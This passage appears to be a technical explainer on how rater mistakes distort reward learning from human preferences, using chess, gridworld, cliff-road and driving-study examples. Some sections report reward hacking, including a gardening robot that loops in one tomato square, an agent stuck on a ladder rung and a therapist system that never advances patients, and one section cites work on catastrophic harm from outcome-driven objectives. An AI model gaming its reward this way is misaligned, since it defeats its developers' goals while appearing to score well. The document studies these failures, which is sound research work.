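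| Source of error | More comparisons | Noise parameter | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Average them out | Allows for them | Averages them out |
| Mistake shared by all raters | Measure the wrong preference more precisely | Treats it as indecision | Makes the wrong verdict more certain |
| Ceiling | Help only below the ceiling | Does not help | Overrules the few who see further |

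Random mistakes are easy to correct by taking a majority vote among raters. If nine independent raters each prefer the sacrifice with probability 0.82, the majority prefers it about 99% of the time. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that a chess model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating could play above that rating. Choosing the model's most probable moves amounts to a majority vote among the players it imitates, which filters out their individual mistakes. The paper's proof covers an expert whose mistakes are uniformly random, so it doesn't extend to a good sacrifice that nearly all the players would reject.

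If all nine raters share the club player's misjudgment, each prefers the sacrifice with probability 0.18, and a majority prefers it about 1% of the time. Lowering the scale factor from 10 to 1 raises the predicted preference for the sacrifice from 0.18 to 0.46, but no positive scale factor can raise it above one half.

*Odds Law* (2026) considers voters whose shared influences give each of them the same chance of being right on a particular question. As the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that this shared chance is below one half. If 5% of positions contain a sacrifice that most players misjudge, and players do better than chance on the rest, a very large panel will be wrong on those positions, or about 5% of the time. When the shared influences leave everyone only slightly better than chance, voting still reaches the right answer but needs more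 voters.

Averaging helps less when raters share some of their errors. If the raters' biases have correlation ρ, the variance of the average bias in a panel of k raters is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one rater. Arbuzov calculates that with ρ = 0.9, twelve raters reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent raters would. The random noise in their average falls to 0.29 of one rater's, so the average is much more consistent than a single rater's judgment but almost as biased.

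*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in nine now-superseded language models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors were so correlated that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On a separate test in which the models chose the better of two answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. Standard methods for weighting the votes, including one that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors.

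Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six independent judges on the same questions. However, the answers counted as correct also came from human opinion, so a mistake shared by most people would have been scored as correct. The estimate therefore can't rule out errors like the one in the sacrifice example. *JABER* (2026) proposes a more cautious way to combine human and AI labels, which treats agreement as possible evidence of shared bias as well as of a correct answer.

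### How a ceiling limits training

The club player's errors are worst for the best move, as is typical when a rater's skill limits which moves they can judge. A system that often blunders will learn from the player's judgments to blunder less, but once it plays better than the player can recognize, training on the same judgments will lead it to abandon good moves.

A standard formula for the result of RLHF shows both effects. The trained system's probability for each move is proportional to its probability before training times exp(score/λ), where λ controls how far training shifts the system from its starting point. The table below uses the player's estimates as scores and sets λ to 0.1.

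| System | Sacrifice / solid / blunder before training | After training | Win chance before | Win chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% / 50% / 20% | 11% / 86% / 3% | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| Strong | 70% / 28% / 2% | 36% / 64% / 0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |

The same rater improves the weak system and harms the strong one. As λ shrinks toward 0, both end up always playing the solid move and winning 65% of the time.

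*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this formula to study rewards that mix what people find acceptable with something irrelevant. In one of its examples, RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward seemed predictive during training. The club player's estimates would seem predictive too, since they put two of the three pairs in the right order. A developer who checked them on a weak system's games would find few problems, because weak systems seldom play good sacrifices.

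Some raters can recognize stronger play than others, but voting loses this advantage by counting all raters equally. If a quarter of the raters understand the sacrifice and choose it 82% of the time, while the rest choose it 18% of the time, it wins only 34% of comparisons overall. Developers would do better to give the stronger raters more weight, which requires an independent way to identify them.

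### What the identifiability theorem still guarantees

The club player violates only the identifiability theorem's premise that the rater uses true regret. The other premises can still hold, and if they do, the theorem's reasoning leads to the policies that are optimal according to the player's estimates, which play the solid move.

A good fit does not show whether the player judged the best action correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any set of values for actions corresponds to some reward function. A learner that can choose any reward function can therefore explain the player's choices exactly, by treating the sacrifice as undesirable in itself. Testing the learned reward on more of the same player's comparisons would only confirm that it predicts them well.

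A more flexible preference model has the same limitation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a second model that can capture human preferences without assuming an underlying reward, which helps when the logistic formula is wrong. But the player's preference for the solid move is itself mistaken, and describing it more faithfully would not correct it.

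### Learning rewards with a wrong model of the human

Most theory on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what a person does rather than what they prefer to see. This requires a model of how the person's goals produce their actions. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better actions more often, with probabilities given by the same exponential formula as in the logistic model.

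Skalse and Abate showed that, with unlimited data, this model recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes the truly best action more often than any other in every state. Suppose a player knows the true values of the three moves but is very erratic, with a scale factor of 2. This player chooses the sacrifice 47% of the time, the solid move 35% and the blunder 17%, so the learner still correctly identifies the sacrifice as best. The club player, with a scale factor of 10, makes far fewer random mistakes but chooses the solid move 77% of the time and the sacrifice 17%, so the learner wrongly identifies the solid move as best.

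Recovering the correct ranking of all policies is harder than finding only the optimal ones. For the full ranking, the noisy-rational model tolerates a wrong noise level but no other mistake. A model that assumes error-free behavior tolerates no mistakes, even when the goal is only to find the optimal policies.

These theorems are about actions, but the identifiability theorem for comparisons has a similar requirement. In both cases a learner can cope with inconsistency but not with a wrong order. One advantage of comparisons over watching someone play is that the learner knows which two options the rater saw. If a player never makes the sacrifice, an observer can't tell whether the player rejected it or never considered it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a wrong assumption about the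 person's available options can be catastrophic.

#### How much small mistakes matter

The noisy-rational model also fails if the learner is wrong about how the person expects the world to respond, or about how much the person discounts the future. This result applies directly to a rater who misses the attack after a sacrifice, because that rater is wrong about what follows from a move. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found no guarantee that nearly correct assumptions lead to nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 0.5 means almost no relation. Any mistake about discounting or the world's responses, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

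Very different reward functions can produce the same behavior. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor, leaves the best behavior unchanged because the additions cancel from one step to the next. A learner that assumes this γ therefore can't tell the two reward functions apart. If the true discount factor is slightly different, each step leaves a remainder equal to the difference in γ times Φ(s′). With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a Φ of 1,000, this adds 10 to the reward for entering a state, enough to outweigh true rewards of about 1.

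Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too prove that an arbitrarily small bias in a person's behavior can cause a very large error in the learned reward. But their example places the bias on exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a further assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the human. The assumption is roughly that once raising some reward makes an action less likely to be chosen, raising it further never makes that action more likely.

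Their experiments support the optimistic view. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the assumed model of these people led to small errors in the learned reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learned reward steadily improved as the assumed model came closer to how they flew.

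Skalse and Abate object to the distance measure because two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that nobody has established how often the assumption behind the optimistic result holds. The type of task also explains much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues' learners inferred a single number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so a misjudgment had few ways to distort the result. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. RLHF reward models are closer to Skalse and Abate's case, since they are large neural networks that can learn a separate penalty for each type of move that raters misunderstand.

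Even the optimistic result guarantees accuracy only when the model of the human is nearly right, and a model that expects the club player to choose the sacrifice 82% of the time is far off if the true figure is 18%. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than human biases did when the learner's model accounted for them. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and settled for a nearby reward, unaware of a better one farther away. A learner that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good, much as it would infer that the club player dislikes sacrifices.

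Better models of human error are therefore useful, but they must specify which errors people make. Recent work addresses parts of this problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's behavior stays fixed, which would matter for a rater who learns to appreciate sacrifices halfway through the job. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot identifies which aspects of a task its human teacher covered poorly and asks for comparisons about them. This helps when the teacher left something out but could judge it if asked. It would not help with the club player, who would give the same answer to a more pointed question about the sacrifice.

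## Separating what raters want from what they believe

A club player who rejects a sound sacrifice wants to win but has misjudged the position. A learner that fits the regret model infers from this mistake that the player dislikes sacrifices. Marklund and Van Roy argue that a different preference model can separate goals from beliefs, even when the beliefs are wrong and are not given to the learner.

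### The treasure grid

Their main example is a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the robot stands on the second square of a row of seven, the treasure is on the seventh, and each step gives a reward of -1. In segment A the robot moves one step left, and in segment B it moves two steps right. The row ends in a wall on the left, but the rater believes it wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the treasure's square.

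| | A: one step left | B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps still needed, in fact | 6 | 3 |
| Steps still needed, as the rater believes | 1 | 3 |
| True regret | 2 | 0 |
| Perceived regret | 0 | 3 |

This rater picks A about 95% of the time, while someone who knew about the wall would pick B about 88% of the time. The partial return model cannot represent this disagreement. The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, so the model predicts that the rater will pick A 73% of the time, whatever the rater believes about the wall.

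Now suppose the learner knows about the wall and assumes that the rater does too. The regret model can then explain the rater's choices only if there is a large reward at the left end, so the learner infers one. A robot trained on that reward goes to the leftmost square and keeps moving left into the wall, which would be optimal in the world the rater imagined.

### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's estimate of the future reward from the state where the segment ends:

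bootstrapped return = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V is what the rater thinks the final state is worth, which need not be accurate or assume optimal play. In the treasure example, A scores −1 − 1 = −2 and B scores −2 − 3 = −5. The difference is 3, so the predicted chance of choosing A is again 95%.

The two models therefore predict the same choices for this rater, but they allow different conclusions. A learner using the regret model must calculate values from its reward function and the real environment, so it cannot represent a mistaken value. A learner using bootstrapped return fits V separately, so it can assign the left end a high value but no reward.

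The models also treat the starting state differently. Regret subtracts its full value, while bootstrapped return ignores it. People's judgments in the delivery experiment fell between the two, so neither model describes them exactly. Marklund and Van Roy point out that they could cover both cases by adding a term for the starting state.

### How wrong beliefs can reveal the right goal

Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which the separation works. It concerns tasks that never end, and it has two axioms.

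1. A reward function represents the rater's goals. Of any two probability distributions over complete futures, the rater prefers the one with more expected reward in the long run.
2. The rater has one fixed idea of how the system will act after a segment ends and how the world will respond. The rater prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine for it. They also expect the effects of any segment to fade eventually.

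If both axioms hold, some combination of a reward function and a value function reproduces all the rater's preferences between segments. The reward function in every such combination ranks complete futures as the rater does, even if the continuation the rater imagines is entirely wrong.

The proof depends on comparisons between segments that end in the same state. The rater's beliefs about what happens after that state apply equally to both segments and cancel out, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the segments.

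Marklund and Van Roy use a captured queen in chess to show why this matters. Raters will often choose segments in which White takes Black's queen, and a learner that assumes they compare partial returns will infer that the capture itself carries reward. But suppose two segments end in the same position, and White takes the queen during one but had already taken it before the other began. A rater who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer either, so the learner can infer that the capture carries no reward. Comparisons between different final positions then show that the rater puts a high value on being a queen ahead.

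Comparisons like these establish the order of the rewards. The proof uses very long segments to find their sizes. The rater compares repeating one action with a mixture of the best and worst actions, and the proportion at which the rater's preference switches shows where that action's reward lies between the best and worst. Nobody would collect such data in practice. Short segments are enough with the logistic formula, but the learner must infer sizes from how often raters choose inconsistently. This again makes the method depend on raters' mistakes following a regular pattern, which Knox and colleagues called an undesirable crutch.

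Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the rater's goals, given unlimited comparisons and a learner that knows how the environment works.

| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
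| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return covers the first row because the learner can set every value to zero, which leaves partial return. The third row is the important exception, because a rater who judges by regret scores an action by what they expect it to achieve, even if the segment shows a different result. In the treasure grid, this rater would approve of moving left from the leftmost square even after watching the robot hit the wall and stay put. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return would instead score the square where the robot ended up.

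The separation therefore works only for raters who judge a segment by where it ends. In the delivery experiment, people gave the end state almost its full weight, which is encouraging. But the van always moved according to its rules, so the experiment could not show what people do when a segment contradicts their expectations.

### Tests with simulated raters

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One rater knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the grid wrapped around and so overrated the other three corners, which seemed only a step or two from the goal. Each rater compared pairs of short random walks and chose between them using the logistic formula applied to bootstrapped return.

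The learner recovered the same reward function from both raters. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). To make this test harder, the researchers had removed every pair that ended in the same square. Multiplying one rater's values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Using only pairs that ended in the same square sped it up, most of all when the values were large.

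These are large numbers for such a small task. They amount to 600 comparisons per square, and the total is more than twenty times the 700 human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot. Chess would probably be harder, because the rewards inside unfinished segments are all zero and the segments differ only in value. The simulated raters also followed exactly the model the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the method can work if people judge by bootstrapped return but provides no evidence that they do.

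### Where the premises may fail

The theorem allows false beliefs, but they have to stay the same from one comparison to the next, and the value of a state cannot depend on how the system got there. Suppose a club player thinks less of a position after watching the sacrifice that led to it than if they had seen only the position. They will prefer a segment without the sacrifice even when both segments end in the same position, and the learner will infer that they dislike sacrifices. A similar problem arises when a rater learns while watching, since they may stop believing that the grid wraps around after seeing the robot hit the wall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modeling such updates as an extension.

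Disagreement between raters is less of a problem. If two segments end in the same state, the value each rater assigns to that state cancels out of the comparison, so developers can pool judgments from raters with different beliefs.

The comparisons also have to vary enough to separate reward from value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, discussed below, describes comparisons that don't. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and rewards depend only on the state, the starting state's reward cancels out and the choice depends only on the value of the states reached. Even a learner with the right preference model could not recover the reward from such data.

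A gardening task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows how a learner can go wrong when two explanations fit its data. The robot earned a reward for watering a tomato only on its first visit to each plant. After 1,800 preferences, many of which favored the run that visited more tomato squares, the learner had learned to reward entering any tomato square. The resulting policy looped in a single tomato square. The paper treats this as mistaking a means for an end. But the learner could have made the same mistake without any human foresight in the data, because entering tomato squares and watering new plants usually happened together.

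The last premise is that the task never ends. The theorem recovers rewards only up to a scale factor and a constant added to every step, and the constant can depend on the rater's beliefs. In the five-by-five grid, the raters expect the robot to reach the goal corner and stay there, earning 1 per step. Subtracting this long-run average from each step's reward gives 0 in the corner and −1 elsewhere. If a more pessimistic rater expected the robot to spend half its time in the corner, the rewards would be 0.5 and −0.5. In a never-ending task, all these reward functions rank policies the same way.

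The two sets of rewards can lead to different behavior if the robot can end the task. Under the true rewards of 1 and 0, the robot never gains by stopping. Under rewards of 0 and −1, a robot outside the corner does best to stop at once, provided nothing is earned or lost after the end. The rater's beliefs therefore affect behavior through the constant difference between the two sets of rewards. The same problem can arise in chess, because games end. If an error added 0.01 to the reward for each move, prolonging a game by 100 moves would be worth as much as winning it.

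Developers can fix the constant with the segments described earlier, which continue past the end of the task at zero reward. They can also make every run the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often do this partly because partial return works badly when lengths vary.

### Means mistaken for ends

Mixing the rater's values into the reward gives the system credit for steps that people think lead to success, so it may pursue those steps even when they delay success. For example, a chess system that had learned to count each captured queen as half a win would have a reason to let its opponent promote pawns, so that it could capture the new queens before giving checkmate.

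*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the result can be in an environment with only three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

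Suppose the prize M is 100, ε is 0.01, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving toward the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The system stops one step short of the goal and stays there, which is the worst it can do. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 1 for the intermediate state leads to the same behavior.

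Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of error by a share β, where the learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to scale and a constant. In this example, a β slightly above 2% is enough to cause the failure. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the system gets stuck if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

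Ordinary reward learning can produce a much larger share. When raters judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, fitting partial return recovers the value function itself, so β is 1. With ε at 0.01, the system then gets stuck whenever the prize exceeds about 1.01. These raters already know the true optimal values, so better judgment would not prevent the failure.

A system rewarded with values gains by staying in the intermediate state, because that state has a high value at every step. Staying has an advantage of about −1.97, however, because moving on would have been better, so a system rewarded with accurate advantages loses by staying. This is consistent with the earlier result that a system can treat optimal advantages as rewards without harm.

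An environment is vulnerable when the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues find both features in an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. A system with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. Its learned reward function gives credit each time a patient resists the urge for a minute, but no more once the patient is cured, so the therapist never moves on to longer exercises.

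The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition of β is probably too strict for real systems. A developer would also notice a therapist that never cured anyone, although fixing that fault might only expose another intermediate goal. A later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system does catastrophic harm by pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes, including one learned from human choices.

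### What behavior alone cannot show

The Alignment Theorem seems to conflict with a well-known impossibility result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the person's behavior. For any reward function, some planner would produce that same behavior, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

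The club player who never plays the sacrifice might want to win but misjudge the attack. They might value each move they make for its own sake, in which case they choose perfectly. They might have no goal and play the same moves anyway. Or they might want to lose but always choose the move they think gives them the best chance of winning.

More observation does not help, because the result already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not help either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behavior, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Describing a player who wants to lose is about as simple as describing one who wants to win, because the two descriptions differ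 only by two reversed signs.

They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Guessing wrong could have serious consequences, since whatever policy the observer adopts, some possible goal makes it at least half as bad as the worst mistake available.

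Separating what raters want from what they believe requires assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because no observation can establish them. They infer that people share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But such judgments also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

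Marklund and Van Roy's model avoids the impossibility result because it makes assumptions of this kind. Raters must choose their preferred segment more than half the time, which rules out the player who secretly wants to lose. Beliefs about the future must affect a choice only through the value of the final state. Segments also help because they show what happened after each action. A rater can therefore express whether a goal was met, whereas someone playing a game reveals only which actions they thought would work.

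The first assumption is easy to accept for raters who are trying to do their job, but the second is more doubtful. A player might mark down every sacrifice, wherever it leads, out of habit or taste. The choices would be the same either way, and the learner would always treat them as taste. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines when a known model of the rater's beliefs leaves no ambiguity about the goal, but someone still has to supply the right model.

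### One complete answer

Separating what raters want from what they believe is hardest in the most common case, where a rater compares two complete answers from a language model. If the answer ends the task, there is no later state, so the whole score counts as reward. A rater who mistakes a false claim for a true one then appears to want false claims.

If an answer is part of a longer conversation, its bootstrapped return is its reward plus the value of the conversation so far. Both terms depend on the same text, so any amount can be moved from one to the other without changing any prediction. For example, when a rater prefers the program with more comments, the learner cannot distinguish a liking for comments from a belief that they are a sign the program works.

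Longer segments don't solve this by themselves. The theorem assumes a finite set of states that different histories can share, just as different games can reach the same chess position. But if the state is the full transcript, two different conversations never end in the same state, so the value never cancels.

Developers would need a coarser description of the outcome. They could run both programs and tell the rater that each passed the same tests. If the rater still preferred the program with comments, that preference would reflect something other than a belief about the tests, perhaps a wish for readable code. This is possible when someone can observe the outcome soon afterwards, but the outcome of a research plan may be years away.

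### Guessing how the current policy will do

*SP3O*, from August 2026, does not separate goals from beliefs. Its preference model adds up the discounted rewards in a segment before the last action, then adds the rater's estimate of the return from that action if the policy that produced the segment continues. The estimate may be wrong by up to ν in either direction.

The paper places this model between partial return and regret because the model accounts for future outcomes without requiring the rater to know optimal play. In the treasure grid, a rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around could still correctly predict the progress of a robot that always moves right, because that belief would matter only if the robot headed left.

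The algorithm has no reward model. It estimates the difference between two segments from how often raters choose each one, and adjusts the policy directly. The rater's errors therefore go into the training signal, and the method limits them by using longer segments. If segments have L steps and raters view N steps in total, the error in estimating how well a policy does is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

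(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

The first term grows with L, because longer segments mean there are fewer to average. The second shrinks, because the rater's guess is about a more distant future, which the discount factor γ gives less weight. It shrinks slowly, however. With γ at 0.99, a segment of 50 steps still leaves 61% of the rater's maximum error, and reducing that to 14% takes about 200 steps.

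In tests on three simulated robots, at least one version of the method beat all three rivals on the longest tasks. In one of these tests, the best segment length increased with the number of steps raters could view. But the simulated raters used the reward each run later earned, so they had no false beliefs about the future. A further test trained a language model to be less toxic, using a program that scored each sentence separately, which required no prediction.

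## Which agent the rater has in mind

An action's value depends on who plays the moves that follow. In the first chess example, attacking wins 90% of the time for a player who follows it with the sacrifice, but only 40% for the cautious player, who would make the quiet move instead. Trading wins 70% of the time for either player. A strong rater may see the sacrifice and still prefer the trade because they doubt this player would find it. That rater understands the position but may have misjudged the player.

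Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this guess about the player into the preference model. They keep the logistic formula but replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the rater imagines, written here as π_b:

P(rater prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A₁ − A₂)))

A₁ and A₂ are the sums of Q^π_b(s, a) − V^π_b(s) over the steps of each segment. If the rater imagines optimal play, this is the regret model. If the rater imagines the cautious player, the attack has an advantage of −0.3 and the trade has an advantage of 0. With the scale factor of 10 used earlier, this rater picks the trade about 95% of the time. A rater who imagines an optimal player picks the attack about 88% of the time, although both raters want to win and neither has misread the board.

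The model is narrower than bootstrapped return, which lets the rater assign any value to the final state. In this model, the value must be what some policy would achieve from that state, so the rater can be wrong about the agent's policy but not about how the environment works.

### The road along the cliff

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a road that runs along a cliff. Suppose a car can take this short road or a longer one inland. It gains 20 points for arriving, and loses 4 for taking the short road or 10 for taking the long one. A careful driver always arrives. A careless driver is safe on the long road but goes over the edge on one in five trips along the short road, losing 50 points in addition to the 4 for the road.

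| Who drives | Expected points, cliff road | Expected points, long road |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 16 | 10 |
| Careless driver | 2 | 10 |

A rater will approve of turning onto the cliff road if they expect the car to drive carefully, and disapprove if they expect it to drive carelessly. Training then teaches the car to take the road the rater approved of. A careful car whose rater expected carelessness takes the long road and loses 6 points per trip, while a careless car whose rater expected care takes the cliff road and loses 8.

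The best agent for a rater to imagine is one with the abilities the trained agent will have. The regret model assumes that raters imagine a perfect agent, which is the right assumption only if the trained agent will be close to perfect.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. If the rater's belief puts the advantage of an action off by ε, the trained policy loses at most

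ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The argument needs training to recover the rater's judgments exactly, and the trained agent to take the action those judgments rank highest in each state. An error of ε about one action can then flip a choice only if the true gap is no larger than ε. In the worst case the agent makes this mistake at every step forever, and the losses ε + γε + γ²ε + … add up to ε / (1 − γ).

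They extend the bound to several errors by letting ε stand for the largest of them. But their proof covers only errors in different states, with one misjudged action in each. When a rater misjudges two actions in the same state in opposite directions, the errors add up and can reverse a gap of nearly 2ε.

For example, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action that earns 0.10 and one that earns nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9. The true optimal advantages are 0 and −0.10. A rater estimates them as −0.06 and −0.04, so each estimate is off by 0.06. The trained agent always takes the second action and loses 0.10 per step, or 1.0 in total, which exceeds the bound of 0.6.

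The extension therefore fails for arbitrary errors, and the safe bound is 2ε / (1 − γ). This is the standard bound for a policy that picks the best action according to misjudged action values. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) takes it from a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee.

However, the rater in this example could not have reached those estimates by imagining an agent and working out the consequences. Under any policy, the advantages of the actions it takes average to zero, so at least one action must have an advantage of zero or more. In the example, both are negative. A rater with a coherent belief about the agent always gives the top-ranked action a perceived advantage of at least zero. If that action falls short of optimal play by 0.10, the rater has misjudged it by at least 0.10, so the loss at each step cannot exceed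 the largest error. For an agent that will play optimally, the original bound then holds however many actions the rater misjudges.

Even simple cases require this second argument, because a wrong belief about the agent usually shifts several advantages at once. A rater who mistakes an optimal player for the cautious one puts the attack 0.3 too low and the trade 0.2 too high in the same state. The rater chooses the trade and gives up 0.2, which is within the largest error of 0.3. Real raters probably form their impressions move by move rather than by reasoning from a single imagined player, so relying on the smaller bound would be unwise.

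Both bounds are loose when future rewards matter a lot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves a similar bound, 2γε / (1 − γ), for an error of ε in state values, and notes that this is 198 times the error when γ is 0.99. In a game where the most anyone can lose is 1, an error of 0.01 would then give a bound of 1.98, which guarantees nothing. The bounds show that the loss shrinks as beliefs improve, but they give little indication of how large it will be in a given task.

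### Underestimating a capable agent

Dandekar and colleagues measured the loss directly in a gridworld, using simulated raters. They separately varied how often the raters expected the agent to act at random and how often it actually did. With a flawless agent, the trained policy earned 7.92 when the raters assumed flawless play and 3.47 when they assumed half the agent's actions were random.

The second group of raters resembles people who underestimate a superhuman system. They knew the grid and wanted the right outcome, but their low expectations of the agent reduced its return by more than half. The reason is probably the same as on the cliff road: a plan that only a competent agent can carry out looks reckless to a rater who expects mistakes, so training steers the agent toward plans that would still work despite mistakes it would not make.

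The columns for fallible agents show the opposite mistake. When the agent took random actions, raters who assumed flawless play often trained it worse than raters who expected some mistakes. Telling raters to imagine perfect play is therefore a poor general rule. It suits a nearly perfect system, but most systems are well short of that during training, and one that is superhuman on average may still fail at particular follow-ups.

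Assuming that half of all actions are random is a crude way to underestimate an agent. A person rating a chess engine would not expect it to move at random, but might reasonably doubt that it could play well enough to justify a sacrifice when the follow-up is too hard for people to work out. The loss would then be limited to those few moves, but they may be the ones from which people could learn the most.

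### What people expect of AI systems

There is some evidence that people's expectations go wrong in this way. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked one group to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular mathematics problems, and another to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. The system they used, GPT-3.5, is long superseded, but the study is about people's predictions. GPT-3.5 solved 82% of 414 problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The 911 people who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as those of the group predicting human answers.

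A rater who has a human player in mind will expect an AI system to make mistakes wherever a person would. The rater's error is therefore largest for plans that depend on superhuman play and smaller for ordinary moves. Because the error varies between plans, it can reverse the rater's preference between them.

One strange failure can also lower expectations more than it should. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Parents rated the answers as equally useless, but mistakes a reasonable person wouldn't make reduced trust by 75% more than mistakes a reasonable person might make. A rater who has just watched a system make an absurd mistake may therefore mark down its next ambitious plan, even when the mistake is irrelevant to the plan.

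Other studies disagree about the overall direction of the error. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Nathan Meikle's experiments, which the University of Kansas described in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, found instead that people underestimated AI because they tend to underestimate anything that grows exponentially. None of these studies asked people to compare segments for training, and people's beliefs about whether an AI system will solve a problem are only a rough guide to their beliefs about how it will finish a plan. It seems safest to expect errors in both directions, with underestimation most likely where the system's play is least like a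 person's.

### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an agent change the preferences of real people. They recruited 259 participants to judge driving. They primed one group to think of the agent as a safe driver and another to think of it as unsafe, and did not prime a control group. Of the 146 people who passed the checks, the researchers analyzed 46 in each group.

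The safe and unsafe groups differed in their preferences. If priming had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the control group.

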